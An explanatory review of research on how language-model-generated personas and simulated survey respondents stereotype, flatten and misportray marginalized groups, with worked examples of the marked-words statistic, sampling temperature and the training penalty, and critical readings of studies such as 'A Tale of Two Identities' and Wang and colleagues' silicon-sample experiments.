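# How synthetic data misrepresents marginalized groups

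## What synthetic data about people is and how it can misrepresent them

Synthetic data is text that a language model generates for use in training another model, testing a model, or studying people. Researchers were already simulating data in the 1970s to make up for records they lacked, but this took special tools and knowledge of the subject. Now anyone with access to a commercial model can generate a thousand survey answers or patient biographies with a one-sentence prompt. Some of this text is written as if by members of minority groups, whom researchers and companies often find hard to recruit.

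*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares self-descriptions by 126 people in the United States with personas (descriptions of imagined people) that three language models wrote in answer to the same questions. Its 2025 preprint includes one such pair. The real person is an African American woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects and has never married. Given those facts, OpenAI's GPT-4o began its persona "As an African American woman", named resilience as a defining trait, and described decades as the only woman and person of color in the room. The woman herself wrote "I am a single parent of 5 children", then described her volunteer work as a patient advocate, the young people she helps to find jobs, and an impaired immune system that keeps her in doctors' offices. She does not mention her race in the passage printed in the preprint.

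GPT-4o had no information about the children or the illness, but an invented person still needs a family, a state of health and some way of spending Saturday. The model based these details on race. When the prompt gave only race, GPT-4o added gospel music, natural hair care and Sunday dinners with cousins. None of these details is insulting, and a real woman might mention any of them. The researchers chose the pair to illustrate a pattern, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

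### Representational harm

Writers on fairness in machine learning separate two kinds of harm, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits to Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocational harm deprives members of a group of a job, a loan or a home. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, which affects what other people believe about that group. For example, a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls" lowered the standing of Black girls without denying anyone a loan.

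Flattering text can do this kind of harm too. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treating some trait as a sign of truly belonging. The paper cites the "model minority" myth as a flattering example. In this sense, attributing to a person what people commonly believe about their group is stereotyping even when the belief is kind. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) reports that GPT-4 described a Black man as tall and athletic, two words on a published list of stereotypes about Black people.

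The term "marked group" comes from linguistics. English marks the plural with an "s" and leaves the singular bare. Similarly, speakers mention a marked group's identity because it departs from an assumed default, such as white or non-disabled. In one collection of descriptions generated by GPT-4, a white man worries about sunburn, while an Asian woman is described as having eyes that hold the secrets of her ancestry.

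Another distortion is flattening, which means showing less variety among a group's members than actually exists. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found that models answering as nonbinary people repeatedly mentioned the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one human respondent used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders imagine it instead of as its members describe themselves. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's opinion on immigration, it gave a sighted person's idea of how blindness affects political opinions, mentioning "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

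Omission leaves a group out or includes it far less often than its share of the population. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in model output, reports that models default to majority populations when a prompt names no group, and that transgender and nonbinary people are often absent altogether. Sanitizing removes hardship, conflict, anger or inequality from the portrayal. Cheng and colleagues checked generated Black and white personas against a list of stereotypes that includes the word "poor", and none of the personas was poor.

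A reader can spot a stereotype in a single text, but flattening and omission show only across a collection, because any one persona may be reasonable. Omission and sanitizing are also harder to show because whoever alleges them must say what should have been there. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of erasure, which covers both. An auditor must name what the text plays down, which knowledge it should have reflected, and a better alternative, meaning one that does less to repeat a past injustice. For example, a summary that leaves out people's nationalities erases nothing if the original document never gave them. An imaginary person has no original document, so the auditor needs another basis for comparison, such as census figures, texts by real people, or the judgment of group members.

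### Who uses such text, and why

Product designers write personas of typical users to keep those users in mind, and language models now produce them in bulk. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction. Participants found the generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. The specialists had little experience of writing personas, which may have made the generated ones seem clearer by comparison. Social scientists have also tried using language models as survey respondents, and companies sell simulated users for product research.

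The largest users of synthetic data may be AI developers. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI between May and August 2024. The participants came from 14 organizations across the United States. The builders used generated text at nearly every stage of development, including as training examples and in test sets, the inputs developers use to check a model's behavior. They also used models to do the scoring that human raters used to do.

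Interviewees repeatedly cited cost as a reason to use synthetic data. One compared automated tests with hiring cybersecurity experts, who could each spend up to 45 minutes on a single sample. Privacy law was another reason. A developer explained that the company must delete real customers' feedback after 30 days but doesn't have to delete a synthetic version. An expert in the same study objected that a model can imitate a group well only if its training data included information about that group, so protecting one person's privacy means sacrificing another's.

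For small groups, the main reason to use synthetic data is that real data is scarce. If a data set has few records of Native American patients, a model can generate more. But a model that has seen little text by a group has little to base those records on, and many of the interviewees said that generated data failed to depict smaller populations accurately. One added that it might even identify real people in those populations.

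Another reason to use synthetic data is to spare people distress. People who label violent or hateful material for a living can suffer psychological harm from it, and a study may upset its participants. Wang and colleagues, who generally oppose replacing people with models, accept this as a reason a researcher might use one. Kapania and colleagues mention having models sort the graphic material while people judge the subtle cases.

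### How a model is trained, and where distortion enters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In the first stage of training, developers run it over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. This is how the model learns grammar, facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that cultures that pass down knowledge by speech leave little text to train on.

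Developers filter the web text they train models on for quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own values shape the definition of quality. In post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, paid workers rank sample answers and the model shifts toward the ones they prefer. Managers and clients often decide which values those workers should apply. Dhingra reports that methods that average many people's preferences make output more uniform. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that blocklists, a safety measure that forbids certain words to keep a system from producing abuse, can also keep it from discussing race at all.

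The last step is sampling, in which software picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, so the less likely word appears much less often, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

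Raising the temperature makes every unlikely word more probable, including words that express minority opinions and words that make no sense in context. Wang and colleagues tested whether this would reduce flattening in GPT-4, using temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The model matched human variety on a count of unusual word sequences only at 1.4, where it wrote gibberish, and it still fell short on three other measures.

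Wang and colleagues trace flattening to the training penalty, which they say rewards the likelier text. But on average the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, so a model that learned perfectly would produce a rare opinion as often as it appears on web pages, though the penalty cannot correct those frequencies toward what group members would say. Post-training probably narrows the range further. In a hundred answers per question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's alignment work. Yet Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small model whose makers removed moralizing answers from its training examples, also gave less varied answers than people did, so safety training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

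### Text about a group and text by its members

Web text rarely records its author's race, gender or disability. A blind woman reviewing a vacuum cleaner has no reason to mention her eyesight, so nothing links her review to the phrase "blind woman". Text that contains the phrase is usually about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. Telling a model to speak as a blind woman therefore steers it toward what others have written about blind women. Wang and colleagues offer this as the cause of misportrayal. In their tests of four models in July and August 2023, misportrayal appeared most consistently for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, two groups that outsiders discuss a great deal. On the question of what life is like in America, it also appeared for white people, who seldom remark on their own whiteness.

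If the explanation is right, a cue that accompanies people's own writing, such as a name, should work better than a group label. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to what Black participants had written, though not for every model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) likewise found that using names or an interview format lowered the share of stereotyped self-descriptions across the models it tested. Names can't replace every group label, however, because no name indicates that someone is blind or nonbinary.

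Some practitioners have formed the same impression without running experiments. One builder interviewed by Kapania and colleagues said that most of the available data is about marginalized groups, not by them, so text in such a group's voice "almost feels like a caricature of that group". An expert in the study made a similar point. Other interviewees thought that models could simulate underrepresented people well enough.

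Few of them could settle the question, because they usually checked the output by scrolling through it, which they called "eyeballing". One developer, who wanted test prompts reflecting a range of identities, noticed this way that every response was about tacos, because a single example mentioning Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. That error was obvious, but a caricature that reads smoothly is harder to catch, particularly for a reader who does not know the group. One expert was wary of generated test sets because, if they depict minorities badly, a model can pass the test and still work poorly for those minorities.

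Published research shows similar habits. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 papers from five leading AI and computational linguistics conferences. Forty-seven reused existing data sets, and 46 generated text with a language model. In 32 of the papers, people evaluated the result, but 17 of those 32 gave no basic details about the evaluators. One team built synthetic therapy transcripts from 30 hours of Spanish counseling videos on YouTube without considering the patients' social or cultural backgrounds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call the outcome cultural scarcity, the systematic loss of context and alternative perspectives. The papers most often used BART and GPT-2, both long obsolete, so the study is better evidence about researchers' habits than about what current models write.

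Collecting data through surveys or labeling requires asking people, who can refuse, object to the question, or later demand that their data be removed. Kapania and colleagues argue that synthetic data removes many of these opportunities, and that some developers value it for that reason, since it lets them avoid consent forms and deletion requests. Several interviewees also feared that repeated training on generated text would degrade later models. Kapania and colleagues, who all worked for a large technology company at the time of the research, still warn against reading their findings as a case for restricting synthetic data, because many evaluations would never happen without generated test cases. Their interviewees suggested consulting experts or community members about uses and test results, though nobody had settled when to ask them or how much their answers should count.

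## Generated personas compared with people's own self-descriptions

*A Tale of Two Identities*, the source of the engineering manager's example, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It sought out more members of small groups than a random sample would contain. The final sample of 126 had 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 white, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native and 21 Hispanic participants, plus six who were multiracial or gave another background.

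Participants first gave their age, gender, race, nationality, occupation and relationship status. They then described themselves, their aspirations, their defining traits, an average day, their values and their skills. The researchers introduced the survey as a study of how people express their identities, without mentioning AI. To exclude chatbot-written answers, they disabled pasting and ran the text through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote it. They removed 15 of the 141 participants for this reason, which left 756 answers.

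In the spring of 2025, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek v2.5 answer as each of the 126 participants. Each model answered as each person four times, using a different prompt each time. The first prompt gave only the person's race, the second added age, the third added gender, and the fourth added occupation, country of birth and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

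### The words typical of each group

The researchers first ranked words by TF-IDF, a score that rises the more often a word occurs in a text and falls the more texts contain it. The top fifteen words included "african", "atlanta", "resilience" and "vibrant" for generated Black personas, and "roots" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") for Hispanic ones. Real people of every race mostly used the same plain words, such as "people", "work", "life" and "time".

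Some of the generated words had little to do with race. "Community" ranked near the top for both white and Black personas, so these lists mix a model's general style with its treatment of particular groups. To separate the two, the researchers used the marked-words method, which *Marked Personas* (Cheng and colleagues) introduced. It compares texts about a marked group with texts about the assumed default and picks out the words that distinguish them. The statistics come from political science, where *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used them to find the words that distinguish one party's US Senate speeches from the other's.

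### How the marked-words method works

Counting alone would give misleading results. A word that occurs three times in one group's texts and never in the other's has an infinite ratio, though three occurrences may be chance. The method deals with this by adding the word's count in a larger collection to both sides, and by dividing the difference by a measure of its uncertainty. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, the larger collection is the full set of texts. The score for a word is

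*z* = (ln *O*₁ − ln *O*₂) / √(1/(*c*₁ + *p*) + 1/(*c*₂ + *p*)), where *O*₁ = (*c*₁ + *p*) / (*N*₁ + *P* − *c*₁ − *p*)

and *O*₂ has the same form. Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the groups' total word counts, *p* is the word's count in the full collection, and *P* is the collection's total.

In a hypothetical example, the word "heritage" appears 60 times in 10,000 words of Hispanic personas, 10 times in 10,000 words of white personas, and 150 times in the full collection of 50,000 words.

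1. Add the collection's counts to each group's. "Heritage" now has 210 occurrences in 60,000 words on the Hispanic side and 160 in 60,000 on the white side.
2. Convert the counts to odds, meaning occurrences of the word divided by all other words. These are 210/59,790, or 0.00351, and 160/59,840, or 0.00267.
3. Subtract the natural logarithms of the odds. The result is 0.273, which corresponds to odds 1.31 times as high. The raw counts gave odds six times as high, so the smoothing is cautious.
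4. Estimate the variance of that difference as 1/210 + 1/160, or 0.0110. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.105.
5. Divide 0.273 by 0.105. The score is 2.60.

If the two groups used a word equally often, its score would fall above 1.96 or below -1.96 by chance only about 5% of the time. "Heritage" passes this threshold, so it counts as a marked word. Suppose "quilting" occurs three times in the Hispanic personas and nowhere else. Smoothing changes the counts from three and zero to six and three, which gives a standard error of 0.71 and a score of 0.98, so "quilting" does not count as a marked word.

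In a vocabulary of 2,000 words, about 100 would pass the threshold by chance even if the groups did not differ. The formula also treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, although a persona that mentions heritage once is likely to mention it again. Scores grow with the amount of text too, and the models wrote far more than the participants did. The highest-scoring words are therefore more informative than the number of words that pass. The table gives examples from the top ten words for each group in *A Tale of Two Identities*, with white as the comparison group.

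| Group | Generated personas | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design |

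A few of the words in people's self-descriptions, such as "math" and "anime", would look like stereotypes if a model had produced them. There were 26 Asian participants, so a few anime fans could put the word on the list. People mention things that others associate with their group, but they mostly write about other subjects.

Each model also had its own stereotypes. According to the preprint of *A Tale of Two Identities*, GPT-4o tended to place Black personas in Atlanta, Asian personas in San Francisco, and white personas in the Midwest or Oregon. Gemini's Black personas talked about "hustle" and "grinding", and its Asian personas talked about Korean dramas and boba tea.

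### Positive stereotypes

Very few of these words are insulting. Cheng and colleagues had already found the same in 2,700 personas covering 15 combinations of race and gender, which they generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between December 2022 and May 2023. The only words from the published list of stereotypes about Black people that appeared in generated Black personas were positive-sounding ones such as "athletic", never "criminal", "lazy" or "dangerous". People who wrote to the same prompts used a broader range of words from the list, but the generated personas contained more stereotype words overall.

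A toxicity filter detects insults, threats and slurs, so it would not flag these personas. Human raters might accept them too. In a rating guide that OpenAI published, the criterion closest to stereotyping was "Denigrates a protected class", which does not cover positive stereotypes such as calling someone athletic. Cheng and colleagues suggest that raters may have overlooked positive stereotypes for this reason, though they could not establish how OpenAI had trained the models they tested.

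A fixed list of stereotypes also misses a lot. The list of Black stereotypes included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used to describe white men, so its white personas scored higher on that list than its Black personas did. The marked-words method, which needs no list, picked out "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women. When Cheng and colleagues had the models write stories about people from named groups, "martial arts" distinguished the stories about Asian characters, while only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished the default groups' stories.

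Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can do harm, citing research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behavior. They also argue that expecting people to be resilient makes their hardships seem normal. However, that research is about expectations among people, and neither persona study measured how reading generated personas affects people.

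Even attempts to counter a stereotype can single a group out. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training against bias caused this. Mentioning independence only when describing women implies that it is notable in a woman.

*A Tale of Two Identities* measures the positive tone with two programs that rate text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). One of them, a neural network called RoBERTa, gave generated Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic participants' own answers 0.48. For Black people, the averages were 0.81 and 0.55. White personas also scored higher than white participants, at 0.77 against 0.59, and that gap of 0.18 is larger than the gap of 0.08 for Asian people. The paper's conclusion that the models inflate positivity most for minority groups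 is therefore only partly right, because much of the inflation is general. The larger gaps for Hispanic and Black people are based on the answers of 21 and 28 participants, respectively.

### Variety within a group

The same study tested for flattening with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and a group's semantic diversity as the average distance between all pairs of its texts. Human answers scored 1.910. Generated answers scored 1.621 when the prompt gave only race and 1.713 when it gave the full profile, so the extra detail closed about a third of the gap with human answers.

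These numbers are too high for the printed formula, because the average distance among many texts cannot rise much above 1. The researchers probably doubled the result, as they do explicitly in their formulas for two other measures. The scores can still be compared with one another.

Differences between groups were larger. With race-only prompts, diversity was 1.684 for white personas, 1.388 for Black, 1.190 for Hispanic, 1.110 for Asian, and 1.101 for American Indian or Alaska Native. Human answers from all five groups fell between 1.857 and 1.974. The gap between white personas and the others is stronger evidence of flattening than the overall average. Some repetition was inevitable, because each model received the same race-only prompt for all 26 Asian participants, while the human answers came from 26 different people. But the white personas also came from identical prompts, and they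 varied far more.

The study's other measures are less informative. One is surprisal, defined here as the average distance between each sentence and the next, so a text that jumps between topics scores higher. Human answers scored 1.276 and full-profile personas 1.267. This difference of less than 1% is statistically significant, but with thousands of texts a test can detect gaps too small for any reader to notice. Race-only personas scored 1.165 and were more clearly formulaic.

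The complexity score combines how rare a text's words are with how far apart they are in meaning. Full-profile personas scored 1.717 and people 0.656. The formula as printed cannot exceed 1, so these figures also seem to be on another scale. In a breakdown by race that stays within the limit, the generated texts also score about twice as high as the human ones. The paper's introduction calls this "syntactic complexity", but the measure ignores grammar and mainly shows that the models used fancier words.

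The paper also reports that minority personas were more "novel" than white ones, and interprets this as a sign of exaggerated differences between races. But its formula measures how far a group's diversity is from that of the whole collection, in either direction, so a very repetitive group counts as novel. The five generated groups rank in exactly the opposite order on novelty as on diversity, so novelty adds little evidence beyond diversity.

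Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *When AI Writes Personas*. They used GPT-4o to generate 450 personas, many of them people with addictions, and scored the descriptions on eleven measures of vocabulary. Neither gender nor country predicted any of the scores, and age had only a tiny effect on two. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words. A farmer's description that kept repeating the word "farm" scored 0.59, and a college student's scored 0.82.

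The results are compatible because these measures count repetition within a single description. If a hundred personas each mentioned "heritage" once, each could have a rich vocabulary, and the hundred together would still form a stereotype. Sethi and colleagues also generated 150 personas with five models. The richest vocabulary was in those from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose Asian personas featured boba tea and Korean dramas. They did not test race, and they warn that their result does not rule out bias.

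### Race in the prompt

*A Tale of Two Identities* did not compare models and participants under quite the same conditions. Every prompt named the person's race, whereas the open questions did not ask participants to write about theirs. Participants had also just selected their race on a form, so they may have seen no need to repeat it. The prompt in the preprint's appendix also gave the models an instruction that participants did not receive: "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." If the only detail given about the persona is that the person is Black, a model can hardly follow that instruction without writing about being Black.

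Effort probably differed too. The survey asked for at least 500 words per answer but allowed only 30 minutes for all six, so meeting the minimum would have required typing 100 words a minute without pausing. The engineering manager's printed answer is three sentences. The models had to write at least five or six sentences and aren't subject to fatigue. Hurried people use plain words, which could explain some of the gap in complexity.

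The full-profile prompts address part of the objection, since they gave the models a job and a relationship status to write about. This helped for some groups. White personas' marked words became "husband", "bakery" and "clients", and Asian personas' marked words included "students" and "physicians", while "heritage" and "kimchi" dropped out of the top ten. But Hispanic personas kept "abuela", "roots" and "vibrant", Black personas kept "resilience", and American Indian personas kept "ancestor" and "elders". A lack of other material cannot explain these words. The instruction to reflect the persona strongly might still explain them, because every version of the prompt included it and no group of participants received it.

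Cheng and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by reusing texts that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea collected for *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal* (2022). In that study, Black and white Americans described themselves and then imagined being the other race. White people's imitations of Black people contained the most stereotypes, so people also exaggerate when asked to imagine being another race. The generated personas still contained more stereotype words than the human texts.

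Adding detail to a persona prompt may do little to make the generated text more varied. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) examines the use of personas to diversify generated training text. Short, coarse persona descriptions led to text with as varied a vocabulary as long, detailed ones did.

### How the form of the prompt changes the result

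How a prompt conveys identity seems to matter more. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tests nine kinds of prompt, which combine three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signaling race and gender, on five models with downloadable weights from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. To assign the role, a prompt addresses the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asks it to think of such a person, or presents the facts as answers in an interview. To signal race and gender, it states the group in ordinary words, lists it under category labels, or implies it with a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

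Before counting marked words, the researchers deleted any group labels that the models had repeated from the prompt. In the other study, "black", "asian" and "latino" headed the lists of marked words, but the models may only have been repeating their prompts. Even without the labels, "heritage" and "resilience" remained among the most frequent marked words.

Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models, and they usually made self-descriptions more varied as well. In text from Llama 3.3 70B, either one also reduced the differences between groups in the number of marked words. When a prompt written entirely in English asked Gemma 3 to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of its self-descriptions came out in another language, compared with none when the prompt used the interview format.

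Larger models did not do better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced personas with the most marked words and the least variety, while OLMo 2 7B, one of the two smallest models, performed best.

A low count of marked words does not prove that a portrayal is accurate, however. The study had no human self-descriptions for comparison, and the researchers assumed that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone, which is roughly what the human answers in *A Tale of Two Identities* suggest. Names can also fail to convey the intended group. The researchers chose the surname "Jeanbaptiste" to signal a Black American, but one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Such a persona would avoid stereotypes about Black Americans because it does not describe a Black American.

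### Newer models

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They asked each model for batches of 20 "diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 profiles per model. Each profile had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and main interest. They then measured how strongly these attributes were associated using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated, for example when every ethnic group has the same mix of occupations, and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be.

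Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer by this measure, and some associations that weakened in one release returned in a later one. Attributes that looked fair individually could show strong bias in combination. A score of 0 does not mean the personas are accurate, because education and occupation differ between ethnic groups in the real population. Cao and colleagues collected lists of attributes instead of self-descriptions, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 would still mention an abuela when describing itself as a Hispanic accountant.

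## Language models answering surveys in place of minority participants

Researchers who use a language model as a survey respondent give it a profile, such as a person's age, race and political party, and record its answer as if that person had replied. They call the collected answers a silicon sample. The sample can stand in for a minority group only if its answers resemble those of the group's members in content and vary as much. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing answers from four models with answers from group members and from outsiders imitating those members.

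### Members, outsiders and models

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific. The study covered 16 identities: Black, Asian and white people; women, men and nonbinary people; Black women, Black men, white women and white men; Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z; and people with attention deficit disorders, with impaired vision, or with no disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member. Of the outsiders who imitated Black women, for example, 83 were white and 48 were men.

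Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave 100 answers per question for each identity. One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society today, and two more asked for political opinions. For the political questions, the researchers chose the topics on which a large 2022 election survey showed the biggest differences between the identities. For race, these included health care and criminal justice. This choice made the test demanding because it gave the models real group differences to misjudge. In the remaining questions, which were annotation tasks, participants judged whether messages were toxic or rewrote complaints in a positive way.

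All answers were free text. Participants then rated their own answers on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers in the same way. The researchers deleted phrases such as "as a woman" so that the label would not affect the comparison.

### Measuring who a model sounds like

The main measure works in four steps.

1. A program called Sentence-BERT converts every answer into an embedding.
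2. For each of the model's 100 answers, software finds the closest answer by a group member and records the distance.
3. It does the same with the outsiders' answers.
4. A statistical test, Welch's *t*-test, checks whether the two average distances differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose GPT-4's answers are on average 0.30 away from the nearest member's answer and 0.27 away from the nearest outsider's, and each set of 100 distances has a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error of the difference is √(0.06²/100 + 0.06²/100), or 0.0085. The difference of 0.03 is about 3.5 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about 2, so GPT-4 would count as closer to the outsiders.

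Using the nearest answer avoids a problem with averaging across all of them. When a group's opinions vary widely, many answers are far from any single model answer, which raises the average distance even if some members agree with the model exactly. Wang and colleagues also used five other measures. Two compare words and two-word phrases, one averages the embedding distances, and two compare positions on the five-point scale. With six measures and four models, each question produced 24 comparisons per identity. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

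| Identity given to the model | "What is it like to be…" (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

If the models were equally close to both groups, fewer than one comparison in 24 should favor the outsiders by chance. However, the six measures score the same texts, so 16 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be. On political questions, the models also sounded more like outsiders when speaking as women (26 of 48 comparisons) and as members of Generation Z (27 of 48).

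The annotation tasks showed almost no misportrayal. Neither people's own identities nor the identities in the models' prompts made much difference to the answers. This is reassuring for someone who wants a few thousand messages labeled, but it does not show that a model can represent a group's distinctive views.

Language models also misportray groups that are not marginalized, and the strongest result concerned white people. Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal does more harm to groups that others have long spoken for. For example, researchers have blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness, and caretakers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma.

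The models' answers may resemble the outsiders' partly for other reasons. People imitating a stranger may fall back on generalities, and language models write generalities too. The impaired vision category included color blindness, but a model may have written mostly about blindness. Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that a model had probably written six of the outsiders' answers about nonbinary people, but only two of the nonbinary participants' own. That would make the outsiders' answers slightly more like the models', though probably not by enough to explain the result of 16 of 24.

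### Variety within groups

To measure flattening, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of an answer's words and phrases were rare in the other 99 answers, how far apart the answers' embeddings were (by two measures), and how many of the five scale positions appeared. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and measure. The count of scale positions is the least reliable measure because people chose their own positions while GPT-3.5 assigned the models' positions and may have avoided some, a problem the other three measures don't have.

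This flattening affected white men as well as Black women. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether flattening affects some groups more than others. In July 2023, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each about Black, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies and horror stories. They then measured the similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

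Texts about Black Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are modest. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about Black Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among white Americans there was no gender difference.

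Six alternative ways of calculating similarity gave the same overall pattern. Repeated labels might account for part of it, since at least some of the texts contained phrases such as "An African American man". Lee and colleagues connect the result to the finding in social psychology that people tend to see low-status groups as more alike than high-status groups, even when they belong to the low-status group. A model could have learned this tendency from what people write.

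### Does training erase minority views?

A worked example shows why cross-entropy, the training penalty that Wang and colleagues blame for flattening, is an unlikely cause. Suppose 70% of the relevant training text expresses view A, 20% view B and 10% view C. If a model gives these views the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, its average penalty is

−(0.7 ln *a* + 0.2 ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*).

A model that matches the true shares has a penalty of 0.80. One that exaggerates the majority, with probabilities of 91%, 7% and 2%, has a penalty of 0.99. A model that gave view C zero probability would have an infinite penalty. Minimizing the penalty therefore doesn't by itself favor the majority or erase minority views. Real models never reach the minimum, though, and they have fewer examples of rare views to learn from.

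A low temperature does favor it. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results:

- 0.7² = 0.49, which becomes 91%
- 0.2² = 0.04, which becomes 7%
- 0.1² = 0.01, which becomes 2%.

One person in ten holds view C, but only one simulated answer in fifty expresses it. This example assumes that a single word determines the answer. In a longer text, the software makes the same adjustment at every word. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the adjustment can't explain the flattening they found. Temperature may matter in other studies, such as *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which requested a temperature of 0.7 from the models that allowed it. At that setting, views A, B and C would make up 81%, 14% and 5% of the simulated answers.

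Post-training is a more likely cause. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models on two tasks with human data for comparison. In one, models chose which of 88 colors goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, they chose which of two animals or politicians is more similar to a third. Answers from models trained on human or AI preferences were usually no more varied than those from versions without that training, and often less varied. But no model matched human variety on the color task, and only a few models, all without preference training, matched it on the similarity task. Post-training therefore seems to be only part of the cause. Wang and colleagues could not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because all four of their models had some form of both.

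Because training texts aren't linked to their authors, the model's answers would also be narrower, even if it reproduced those texts perfectly. If most pages that mention nonbinary people discuss pronouns, most of the model's answers as a nonbinary person will too. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites related evidence from experiments on risky decisions, in which models' behavior was closer to how people expect others to behave than to how people actually behave.

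After training, models retain some information about groups that doesn't appear in their answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity recovered the range of opinions in each group better than the model's answers did. Similarly, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding that models are better at describing how a group's opinions are distributed than at simulating its members. A researcher might therefore learn more by asking a model what share of a group holds each view than by asking it to answer as a hundred members.

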